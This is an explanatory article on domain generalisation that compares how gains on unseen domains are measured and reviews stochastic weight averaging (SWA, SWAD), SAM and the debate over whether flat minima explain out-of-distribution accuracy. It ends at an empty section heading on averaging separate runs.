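# Weight averaging, mixup and selective mixing for accuracy on unseen domains: SWA, Mixup and LISA

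## Unseen domains, in-distribution baselines and how a gain is measured

Domain generalisation aims to train models that work on data from sources absent from their training set. Three common methods change how a model is trained and add little computation. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the parameters collected along one training run and uses the result as the model. Mixup trains on blends of two examples and their labels. LISA is a selective form of mixup that blends only pairs of examples that meet a rule about their labels and sources. None of the three needs a new architecture or any data from the unseen sources. How much they help has to be measured, and the result depends a good deal on what counts as a gain.

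Camelyon17, a standard example from pathology, contains small image patches from breast-cancer tissue slides at five hospitals, and the task is to recognise which patches contain tumour. Researchers train a classifier on patches from some of the hospitals and test it on patches from another, which stains and images tissue differently. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained a range of models on this task. Models with 95% accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% on patches from the unseen hospital.

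### Domains and kinds of shift

A *domain* is a source or condition of data, such as one hospital or one period of time. *In-distribution* (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the same domains as the training data. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on test data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. The usual baseline is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which is just ordinary training: it ignores the domains and looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples,

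$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

Under *domain shift*, none of the test domains occur in the training data, as with the unseen hospital. Under *subpopulation shift*, the test groups all occur in training, but in different proportions. Some datasets combine the two. FMoW, for example, has satellite images from 2002 to 2013 for training and from 2016 to 2018 for testing, and its score is the model's accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst.

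A second set of terms describes what changes in the data. Under *diversity shift*, the inputs change but their relation to the labels stays the same, as when the same kinds of tumour appear under a new stain. Under *correlation shift*, the relation between some feature and the label changes. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to treat chest tubes as a sign of collapsed lungs because the two often appeared together in X-rays. Doctors insert the tube after diagnosis, so undiagnosed patients don't have one. An association that holds in training but fails at test time, like this one, is called a *spurious correlation*. *OoD Bench* (2022) compared algorithms on two groups of benchmarks, each dominated by one of these shifts, and found that algorithms that were strong on one shift had limitations on the other. A method's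 average over a mixed set of benchmarks therefore depends on the proportion of each kind.

Under *label shift*, the proportions of the classes change, for instance because a disease becomes more common. The usual definition also requires that the distribution of inputs within each class stay the same. In a table comparing kinds of shift, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) instead holds fixed the probability of a label given the input.

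In a clinical example from the same paper, a model detects mentions of substance abuse in notes from two sites. One site deliberately chose training notes with many such mentions, but later sends its ordinary notes. A model that has learned to identify the site by its writing style will then overestimate substance abuse there. The relation between site and label has changed, but this is not domain shift, because both sites occur in training.

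### DomainBed and the choice of validation data

Papers on domain generalisation once differed in their networks and tuning budgets, and some did not state how the final model was chosen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common testbed meant to remove these differences. Its first version had seven image datasets and nine algorithms, including ERM and a version of mixup. The protocol holds out one domain of a dataset, trains on the others, tests on the held-out domain, and repeats this for each domain. PACS, for example, has four domains (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches), so its score is the mean result of four experiments.

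Every algorithm gets the same tuning budget, a random search over 20 hyperparameter settings for each hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the study three times with fresh settings, initial weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total. When they selected models on the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule. ERM also beat the best published averages on the four datasets they compared. They suspected that the larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning explained this result. Some of the gains in earlier papers may have come from weak baselines.

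The random search produces 20 trained models, from which one must be chosen. *Training-domain validation* sets aside a fifth of each training domain, pools these parts and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This works if the test domain resembles the training domains. If all the training domains share a spurious correlation, the validation data share it too, and selection favours models that exploit it. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports this problem, with checkpoints that did well in validation but badly on the test domain.

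*Oracle* validation picks the model on a sample of the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each algorithm 20 such looks, one per hyperparameter setting and only at the end of training. They still did not regard the result as a valid benchmark score, since it requires access to the test domain. It shows roughly what an algorithm could reach if model selection were a solved problem. (They also tried holding out one training domain at a time for validation, which on the whole did worse than pooling.)

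For subpopulation shift a common choice is *worst-group* validation. A group is usually a combination of label and attribute, which is how *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines it: water birds photographed over land would be one group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all groups,

$$\min_{g}\ \mathrm{acc}(f;g),$$

and the rule picks the model for which this minimum is highest on the validation set. A model with 90% on average and 80% in its worst group then beats one with 95% and 60%. The price is that somebody must label the groups in the validation data.

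The choice of validation method can reverse a ranking. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in all training domains. In DomainBed, IRM averaged 66.0% with training-domain validation, one point below ERM, and 69.2% with the oracle, 0.3 points above ERM. The reversal comes entirely from Colored MNIST, a synthetic dataset of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in two domains and the opposite label in the third. On that dataset, switching to the oracle raised IRM from 51.8% to 70.2%, but ERM only from 52.0% to 58.5%. Over the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.1 points below ERM with training-domain validation and 1.8 points below with the oracle.

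*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) also criticises DomainBed for defining the task in a way that leaves out pretrained weights, which may already contain information about the "unseen" domain, and for optimising for one test domain at a time. The PACS results fit the first criticism. ERM, starting from a pretrained network, reached 97.8% with photographs hidden and 79.1% with sketches hidden, though photographs may also just be easier.

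WILDS (Koh et al., 2021) is a collection of datasets with distribution shifts that come from real applications. It includes Camelyon17, FMoW, the wildlife photographs of iWildCam and the online comments of CivilComments. Each dataset has a standard split into training and test data, so researchers do not rotate the held-out domain as they do in DomainBed.

### Four ways to measure a gain

The simplest measure of a gain is the method's OOD accuracy minus that of ERM. This difference shows which model to use in the unseen domain, but not why it is better. A method that improves accuracy both in-distribution and on unseen domains will also score well.

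Worst-group or worst-domain accuracy can reveal failures that the average obscures, and Colored MNIST is again an example. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that baseline algorithms had high accuracy when the held-out domain was one of the two with the usual colouring, but did poorly on the one with reversed colours. This gap remained when another training domain with the usual colouring was added, but nearly disappeared when the added domain had reversed colours. Worst-domain accuracy therefore depended on whether the training domains included a reversal.

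Another measure is the share of the ID–OOD gap that a method closes. If ERM has a gap of 20 points and a method has a gap of 15, the method has closed a quarter of it. But a gap can also shrink because in-distribution accuracy falls. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) give a similar caution about a closely related gap, between training accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images. They note that the run with the smallest gap may be less accurate on both the training data and the corrupted images.

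*Effective robustness* is OOD accuracy above what ID accuracy predicts. One trains many baseline models, plots OOD against ID accuracy, fits a curve $\beta$ through the points and computes for a new model $f$

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose the baselines for a dataset lie on the line OOD = 1.5 × ID − 65, where OOD and ID are accuracies in percent. ERM has 90% ID accuracy, so its OOD accuracy is 70%. Three hypothetical methods compare with ERM as follows.

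| | ID | OOD | OOD gain over ERM | Share of gap closed | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90 | 70 | – | – | 0 |
| Method A | 92 | 73 | +3 | 5% | 0 |
| Method B | 90 | 73 | +3 | 15% | +3 |
| Method C | 84 | 68 | −2 | 20% | +7 |

Method A has no effective robustness, because any other baseline with 92% ID accuracy would also reach 1.5 × 92 − 65 = 73% OOD accuracy. Its three-point gain would still be useful to a hospital. Method B has the same OOD accuracy, but none of its gain comes from better ID accuracy. Method C scores best on the last two measures but is the worst model in the table to use in practice. Effective robustness helps explain a gain, but neither it nor the share of the gap closed is a good test of whether there is one.

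Published fits apply the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, to both accuracies instead of using raw percentages. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 92% is about 0.12 on that scale, compared with about 0.05 for a rise from 50% to 52%. This can change the conclusion about a method. A probit line of slope one through ERM's 90% ID and 70% OOD accuracies predicts about 74% OOD at 92% ID, so Method A would fall a point short of the prediction instead of meeting it.

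### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness makes sense only if ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues tested this on more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large convolutional networks. On many pairs of datasets, the models' ID and OOD accuracies fell close to a single straight line after the probit transform. The fit had an R² of 0.997 between CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and a later re-collection of it, and 0.984 for FMoW. It was looser on iWildCam, which tests on unseen camera locations. There, networks pretrained on the large photo collection ImageNet and networks trained from scratch followed separate lines, with R² values of 0.881 and 0.536 respectively.

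The lines generally did not follow the diagonal, so models still lost accuracy under shift, but by a predictable amount. Changing the hyperparameters, stopping earlier or adding more training data of the same kind moved a model along its line and rarely off it. If a new training method gains a few points of OOD accuracy, that may therefore be no more than better tuning would have given ERM.

Miller and colleagues give a simple model in which such a line must appear. Let the two classes, $y=\pm1$, be Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions with means $\mu y$ and noise $\sigma$. A linear classifier with unit weight vector $\theta$ is then right with probability $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$, so its probit accuracy is $\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma$. Now let the shift multiply the mean vector by $\alpha$, add a push of size $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$ and multiply the noise by $\gamma$. The new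 probit accuracy is

$$\frac{\alpha\,\theta\cdot\mu+\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma}.$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any $\theta$ chosen without knowledge of that direction. The second term therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$, leaving the old probit accuracy times $\alpha/\gamma$. A classifier needs some information about the direction of the shift to leave the line. Miller and colleagues name pretraining on other data as one source. Differences between the training domains might be another, if the test domain differs from them in a similar way.

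The linear trend also had exceptions from the start. With plain Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of 0.44, which rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, as the theory predicts. Camelyon17 showed no precise trend, and the wide scatter persisted after averaging each model over ten training runs. When baselines with the same ID accuracy range from chance to 95% OOD accuracy, there is no fixed reference value for measuring effective robustness.

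### When ID and OOD accuracy pull apart

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found an inverse trend between ID and OOD accuracy on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained with different random seeds, froze all but the last layer and retrained that layer for one to ten epochs with ten seeds each. This gave 1,000 ERM models. Among models from the same network, higher accuracy at the training hospitals mostly went with slightly lower accuracy at the unseen one. The ID differences were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 last layers in parallel, with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features, to cover a wider range. In this larger population, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

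Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models with ten epochs of retraining and put all ten networks in one plot, the trade-off disappeared and the points formed a vertical line, as in an earlier large study. They then trained standard architectures on five more datasets with several methods, including mixup and selective mixup, and recorded every epoch. Four of the five datasets showed some inverse relation between ID and OOD accuracy. On the waterbirds images, where the background is a misleading cue, and on a dataset from Wild-Time, a benchmark of data that change over time, the epochs with the best ID accuracy were clearly different from those with the best OOD accuracy.

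Linear regression gives a simple example of the mechanism. Some features have the same relation to the target in every domain, while others have a relation that differs between training and test. Adding an unstable feature lowers the ID loss, but it raises the OOD loss if the feature's relation to the target changes enough. Training-domain validation then discards models with slightly lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy, so comparing methods under that rule cannot reveal this kind of benefit.

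Teney and colleagues say they cannot estimate how often this happens. They also note that the best systems on Camelyon17 exceeded both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in their experiments by building in knowledge of the task. The trade-off applies to a particular kind of model and training, and a better method may avoid it.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a clean line between ID and OOD accuracy is evidence against the benchmark. If shortcuts failed in the test domain, models that relied on them more would gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy, which would break the line. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they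 examined still show the line. On this view, the finding that ERM is hard to beat is weak evidence about spurious correlations, because most of the benchmarks don't test whether models rely on them.

The argument is convincing when the goal is robustness to spurious correlations. Benchmarks with a line are still useful because they represent milder shifts, such as a hospital whose scanner differs slightly from those in the training set. A method that improves accuracy everywhere is worth having in that setting, but a gain on such a benchmark is not evidence that the model will stop relying on the chest tube.

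Even when better ID accuracy goes with better OOD accuracy on a full test set, the reverse can be true on some subsets of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for such subsets. Their procedure, OODSelect, gives each test example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimize the correlation across models for a subset of a given size. On chest X-rays from an unseen hospital system, the correlation over about 1,800 models was 0.86 for the full test set of 71,433 images and −0.60 for a subset of 55,000. In PACS, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had only 250 of 3,929 images.

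A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so it matters that the models used to choose the subset were separate from those used to test it. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the most often misclassified images gave a weak one, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The makeup of the X-ray subset is less clear. One category of lung-lining findings made up 68% of it against 61% of the full set, a small difference for a subset that reverses the sign of the correlation. Because the subset was chosen after the fact, it also doesn't show that any actual hospital would have patients like these. The result does show that the correlation can be positive over a whole test set even when models with higher ID accuracy do worse on a large part of it.

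## Averaging the weights of one training run: SWA and SWAD on five image benchmarks

Ordinary training keeps one set of weights from a run, usually the last or the one with the best validation accuracy. SWA averages several sets from the same run. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) introduced SWA and tested only its ID accuracy. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method to domain generalisation. The adapted version had a higher average accuracy on five DomainBed datasets than any earlier method in the paper's comparison.

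### How SWA works

Stochastic gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples and moves the weights a short way against it. The learning rate, which sets the length of the step, normally shrinks during training so that the weights settle. SWA changes the last part of training.

Training first runs as usual, either to the end or for about three-quarters of the normal number of epochs (passes through the training data). It then continues with a learning rate high enough to keep the weights moving. This rate can be constant, or it can follow a cycle in which it falls steadily and then jumps back up. At the end of each epoch, or at the lowest point of each cycle, the algorithm adds the current weights $w$ to a running mean. If the mean already contains $n$ sets of weights, the update is

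$$w_{\mathrm{SWA}}\leftarrow\frac{n\,w_{\mathrm{SWA}}+w}{n+1}.$$

Networks with batch normalisation need one extra pass over the training data after averaging. Their layers rescale activations with means and standard deviations collected during training, and the averaged network has none because it never ran during training.

A model with two weights and the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$ shows why the mean of several points in a training run can have a lower loss than any of them. Suppose the learning rate is too high for the weights to settle, and they circle the minimum through the points (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). Each point has a loss of 1. The mean of the first two is (0.2, 0.4), with a loss of 0.2. The mean of all three is about (−0.07, 0), with a loss of about 0.004.

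Izmailov and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real network trained with a constant learning rate on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. At individual points in training, the network had a test accuracy of about 65%, but averaging its weights from epoch 140 onwards gave a network with 81.7% accuracy. Averaging works only if the weights lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. The average of two good networks from different basins can be useless.

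With the same number of epochs as ordinary training, SWA raised CIFAR-100 accuracy on three architectures, from 72.6% to 73.9%, from 78.5% to 79.8% and from 80.8% to 81.5%. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy was already above 93%, the gains were about 0.3 points. On ImageNet, ten epochs of SWA added between 0.6 and 0.8 points to three networks that were already trained, but the baseline networks did not get the ten extra epochs. SWA needs memory for a second copy of the weights, but only one network has to be run at test time.

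SWA does not help every kind of model. Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, tested it on 42 tasks, none of them in domain generalisation. It improved results on only one of ten language tasks and often failed to help transformers.

### From SWA to SWAD

Domain-generalisation benchmarks are a poor fit for this schedule. SWA usually averages fewer than ten sets of weights, which Cha and colleagues considered too few to locate the centre of a low-loss region in a space of 23 million dimensions. The standard DomainBed schedule makes fewer than two passes through DomainNet, so saving one set per epoch would leave almost nothing to average. On small datasets, a procedure that starts late averages weights that already overfit. ERM reached its best validation accuracy on PACS, which has about 10,000 images, in under six epochs.

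SWAD, short for "stochastic weight averaging densely", adds the weights to the mean after every training step. It decides where to start and stop from the loss on held-out data from the training domains. Let $V_t$ be this validation loss at step $t$. Averaging starts at the first step $t_s$ whose loss is the lowest of the next $N_s$ values, counting itself:

$$\min_{0\le i<N_s}V_{t_s+i}=V_{t_s}.$$

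It ends at the first step $t_e$ from which $N_e$ values in a row exceed the starting loss by a factor $r$:

$$\min_{0\le i<N_e}V_{t_e+i}>r\,V_{t_s}.$$

Suppose the validation loss goes 0.50, 0.42, 0.40, 0.41, 0.43. With $N_s=3$, averaging starts at 0.40, because neither of the next two values is lower. With $r=1.3$ and $N_e=6$, it ends where six values in a row are above 0.52. Cha and colleagues used these settings on every dataset except VLCS, where $r$ was 1.2. They chose the settings on validation data, so SWAD still depends on training-domain validation even though it doesn't pick a single checkpoint.

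Averaging at every step and choosing the averaging period by validation loss both contributed to SWAD's accuracy. Across PACS and VLCS, plain SWA with a constant learning rate averaged 81.6% on unseen domains. Averaging at every step over the same fixed period gave 81.7%. Keeping the sparse sampling but choosing the period by validation loss gave 82.2%, and the full method reached 83.0%. The stopping rule mattered only on VLCS, where accuracy fell from 78.9% to 77.6% without it.

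### Results on the five datasets

The experiment used the DomainBed protocol and a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet. The five datasets were PACS, VLCS (photographs from four sources), OfficeHome (everyday objects as art, clip art, product images and photographs), TerraIncognita (wildlife camera images from four locations) and DomainNet (345 classes in six styles). The experiment did not include Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses in the test domain.

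The table gives OOD accuracy in percent. Cha and colleagues took the published ERM results from earlier work and also ran ERM themselves.

| Dataset | ERM, published | ERM, own runs | SWA | SWAD | Gain over published ERM | Gain over own ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.2 | 86.9 | 88.1 | +2.6 | +3.9 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 79.1 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 67.6 | 69.3 | 70.6 | +4.1 | +3.0 |
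| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 50.0 | +3.9 | +2.2 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 44.0 | 45.9 | 46.5 | +5.6 | +2.5 |
| Average | 63.3 | 64.2 | 65.6 | 66.9 | +3.6 | +2.7 |

The headline gain of 3.6 points is somewhat generous because Cha and colleagues trained on DomainNet for 15,000 steps instead of the usual 5,000, which alone raised ERM's accuracy there by 3.1 points. Their own ERM runs are a fairer baseline, and SWAD was more accurate than those on every dataset, by 2.7 points on average. This is a large gain for the benchmark, since DomainBed's original comparison found no algorithm more than one point above ERM. Plain SWA also did well, except on VLCS, where it was worse than ERM.

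SWAD does not change the loss function, so it can be added to other methods. CORAL, which pushes the features of different domains towards the same means and covariances, averaged 64.5% alone and 67.3% with SWAD.

Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, got nearly the same result with a simpler rule. They start averaging close to the beginning of training, at step $t_0$, and include every later step:

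$$\hat\theta_t=\frac{1}{t-t_0+1}\sum_{s=t_0}^{t}\theta_s.$$

This simple moving average does not require a search for a starting or stopping point. The averaged model $\hat\theta_t$ is the one validated, and the version with the highest validation accuracy becomes the final model. It reached 66.5% on the same five datasets, 2.5 points above the 64.0% from the same group's ERM runs. This gain is close to the 2.7 points for SWAD, which a different group measured against its own baseline.

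Averaging also made validation accuracy a more reliable guide for choosing a checkpoint within a run. Arpit and colleagues recorded ID validation accuracy and OOD test accuracy at intervals during each run and calculated the rank correlation between them. On TerraIncognita, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.30 for ordinary training, depending on which camera location was held out, and between 0.52 and 0.90 for the averaged models. An ordinary model's OOD accuracy jumps up and down during training while its validation accuracy barely moves, so the choice of checkpoint is partly luck. Averaging smooths out these jumps. Validation accuracy was still not a good guide for choosing between separately trained models, because the correlation across them stayed poor even with averaging.

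### How much of the gain goes beyond ID accuracy

Cha and colleagues tested whether SWAD improves the model on the training domains as well as on unseen ones. On PACS, they set aside a fifth of the training-domain data as an ID test set and compared SWAD with methods known to improve ID accuracy. These included mixup; CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another; and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which searches for weights for which nearby weights also have a low loss.

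| PACS | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Change in ID | Change in OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.6 | 85.3 | – | – |
| SAM | 97.4 | 85.5 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Mixup | 97.3 | 84.8 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| CutMix | 97.6 | 83.8 | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| SWA | 97.1 | 85.9 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| SWAD | 97.7 | 87.1 | +1.1 | +1.8 |

Every method improved ID accuracy, but among those in the table only SWA and SWAD had a statistically significant gain on unseen domains. CutMix and SWAD differ by 0.1 points in ID accuracy but by 3.3 points in OOD accuracy, where CutMix did worse than ERM. Higher ID accuracy alone therefore does not explain SWAD's result.

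That is weaker than showing that SWAD has effective robustness, because Cha and colleagues did not fit a baseline curve for PACS. SWAD narrowed the ID–OOD gap only from 11.3 to 10.6 points, about 6%. A probit line of slope one through the ERM result would predict about 89% OOD accuracy for a model with 97.7% ID accuracy, and SWAD falls short of that. The true slope for PACS could be much lower, but we can't determine it from the table. The table also covers only one dataset, with three repetitions per method.

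The ImageNet results are clearer evidence that SWAD helps on unseen domains beyond what its gain in ID accuracy would predict. SWAD raised accuracy on the ordinary test images from 76.5% to 77.0%, and on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other artistic renditions, from 36.7% to 38.8%. Given the gain on ordinary images, a slope-one probit line would predict only about 37.3% on ImageNet-R.

By contrast, Arpit and colleagues found that their moving average also helps without domain shift, so much of its benefit may be general. When they pooled all the domains and tested on held-out images from the same pool, averaging raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.8% on PACS and from 77.1% to 83.6% on OfficeHome. The 6.5-point gain on OfficeHome is larger than the four points that averaging added there on unseen domains, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the experiments used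 different training sets.

### The flatness explanation

Cha and colleagues attribute the gain to flatness. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. The loss surface for an unseen domain differs from the one for the training domains. If the shift is small, a point near the center of a flat minimum still has a low loss, while a point near its edge or in a sharp minimum may not. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training tended to stop near the edge of a flat region, and SWA found a more central point with slightly higher training loss but lower test error.

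To turn this idea into a bound, Cha and colleagues define a robust loss, which is the highest training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the weights $\theta$:

$$\hat{\mathcal E}^{\gamma}_{D}(\theta)=\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\gamma}\hat{\mathcal E}_{D}(\theta+\Delta).$$

At a minimum of the ordinary loss, the robust loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus $\tfrac12\lambda\gamma^2$, where $\lambda$ is the largest curvature in any direction. With $\gamma=0.1$, a curvature of 2 adds 0.01 to the loss and a curvature of 200 adds 1. The robust loss is therefore low only where the model fits well and the loss surface is flat.

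Suppose there are $I$ training domains $D_i$ and an unseen domain $T$, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the same rule assigns the labels in every domain. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected loss on $T$ satisfies

$$\mathcal E_T(\theta)<\hat{\mathcal E}^{\gamma}_{D}(\theta)+\frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T)+\max_{k\le N}\sqrt{\frac{v_k\ln(m/v_k)+\ln(N/\delta)}{m}}.$$

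The divergence $\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T)$ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains assign to the same set of inputs. It ranges from 0 for identical domains to 2 for domains with no overlap. The square-root term accounts for having only $m$ training examples. It comes from dividing the space of possible weights into $N$ small regions, where $v_k$ measures how many different labellings the models in region $k$ can fit. A flatter minimum lowers the robust loss and therefore the bound. A second theorem bounds the gap between the loss on $T$ of the model that minimises the robust loss and the best achievable loss on $T$, and this bound includes the same divergence.

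Measurements on PACS agreed with the idea. Cha and colleagues moved the weights a fixed distance in 100 random directions and averaged the rise in loss. The rise was smaller for SWA and SAM than for ERM, and smallest for SWAD, on both the training domains and the unseen one.

### Objections from SAM

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, accept that averaging works but doubt that flatness is the reason. They first point out that the robust loss and the divergence are separate terms in the bound. A flatter minimum lowers only the robust loss, and by the same amount whether or not there is a shift. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect flatness to help especially on unseen domains.

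The problem is worse for many benchmarks. If some property of the images completely separates sketches from photographs, paintings and cartoons, each divergence is 2 and the middle term is 1. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound then holds for any model, flat or sharp. The assumption of one labelling rule also excludes correlation shift.

The other objections concern SAM, which aims at flatness directly by solving

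$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

Finding the exact maximum at every step would be too expensive. SAM instead moves a distance $\rho$ from the current weights in the direction in which the loss rises fastest,

$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert},$$

computes the gradient at that point and applies it to the original weights. This takes two gradient computations per step, so SAM costs about twice as much as ordinary training.

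Flatness doesn't seem to explain the gain from averaging, because SAM, which also trains for flatness, gained much less. It averaged 64.5% on the five datasets, 0.3 points above Cha and colleagues' ERM runs and 2.4 below SWAD. The results varied a lot between datasets, with SAM slightly better than SWAD on VLCS but worse than ERM on TerraIncognita. Ramé and colleagues also measured flatness on OfficeHome, with art as the unseen domain, by summing the curvatures in all directions. SAM's solution was about as flat as a moving average's, or flatter, but it was less accurate on the art images.

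This comparison of SWA and SAM depends on how one measures flatness. Cha and colleagues found that SWA reached flatter minima than SAM on PACS, measured by the average rise in loss when the weights move in random directions. A defender of the flatness explanation could say that this kind of flatness is the one that matters, and that SAM does worse because its minima have less of it.

That reply works less well for the combination of SWA and SAM, which complement each other in distribution. Kaddour and colleagues measured the largest curvature of a network on CIFAR-100 and found 673 for ordinary training, 265 for SWA, 237 for SAM and 117 for an average of weights from a SAM run. Accuracy gains over ordinary training rose as the curvature fell, from 1.6 points for SWA to 1.8 for SAM and 2.2 for the combination.

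The extra flatness did not help on unseen domains. Ramé and colleagues found that adding SAM to a moving average on OfficeHome gave a flatter solution than either method alone, but no better accuracy on the art images. In Cha and colleagues' experiments, SWAD's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 65.5% when SAM replaced ordinary training. They had not tuned SAM's settings for this combination, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that flatter solutions are more accurate on unseen domains.

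Ramé and colleagues instead argue that averaging helps by reducing the variance of predictions, much as an ensemble of several networks does. Models from different points of a SAM run made more similar predictions than those from an ordinary run, so averaging them would remove less variance.

### Does flatness predict OOD accuracy?

Later studies compared many trained models to see whether the flatter ones do better. Ordinary curvature is an unreliable measure of flatness for this comparison because, in many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the curvature without changing any prediction. Adaptive sharpness avoids this problem by scaling each perturbation to the size of the weight it changes.

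In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) applied this measure to 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, after fine-tuning on ImageNet with various settings. Flatter models consistently had higher error on three shifted versions of ImageNet, including ImageNet-R. The learning rate is a likely reason. Higher rates led to flatter solutions but also changed the pretrained features more, and those features made CLIP robust.

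In 50 language models fine-tuned with different random seeds, sharpness was almost unrelated to accuracy on out-of-distribution sentences. Error on one of the test sets ranged from 45% to 95%, yet no rank correlation between sharpness and error exceeded 0.04. For small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, flatter models tended to have lower in-distribution test error, but only among models that used the same data augmentation and mixup setting. The trend was even less clear on corrupted images.

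Andriushchenko and colleagues also analyzed a simple regression model in which each coefficient $\beta_i$ is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, average sharpness at a minimum equals $\sum_i|\beta_i|$, while worst-case sharpness equals $\max_i|\beta_i|$. A low sum suggests good accuracy if only a few of the true coefficients are nonzero, and a low maximum does if many coefficients matter. The measure of flatness that predicts accuracy therefore depends on the data, and nobody knows which one works for a large image model.

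These correlations are across models with different settings, so they don't rule out that making a given model flatter helps it, but they count against using flatness as a general guide to OOD accuracy. Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, reaches a similar conclusion from synthetic classification tasks. Tighter decision boundaries could make the minimum sharper even when the model classified new data perfectly, so a sharp minimum doesn't necessarily indicate memorisation.

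*DGSAM* (2025) argues for a more specific version of the flatness explanation. On DomainNet, SAM reached what the paper calls "fake flat minima", which are flat for the total loss but not for the individual domains. The total loss is an average, so a change in the weights that raises the loss on sketches and lowers it equally on paintings leaves the total unchanged. SAM's sharpness score ranged from 1.63 to 7.86 on the five training domains and was 70.59 on the unseen one. DGSAM, which reduces sharpness in each domain separately, had lower sharpness scores on both the training domains and the unseen domain. This might explain SAM's weak results while still supporting the idea that flatness helps, though low sharpness on an unseen domain is not the same as high accuracy there.

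The most favourable recent evidence comes from the 2026 benchmark of generalisation measures by Nakai and colleagues. They trained many small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and compared how well different measures, computed before any test on corrupted images, identify the network with the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on those images. A score of 0 means picking the best network in each set, and 1 means picking the worst. Sharpness scored 0.144 and its best variant 0.132, compared with 0.178 for clean validation accuracy and 0.394 for random choice.

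Sharpness has only a small advantage over validation accuracy, and the 95% intervals overlap widely (0.097–0.196 for sharpness and 0.111–0.255 for validation accuracy). A small gap also does not guarantee high accuracy. The measures' reliability depended on how the networks differed. In one of the three architectures, many measures were little better than chance at ordering networks that differed only in learning rate, but several sharpness measures did better when the networks differed in weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

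## Averaging separate training runs: DiWA and when averaging fails

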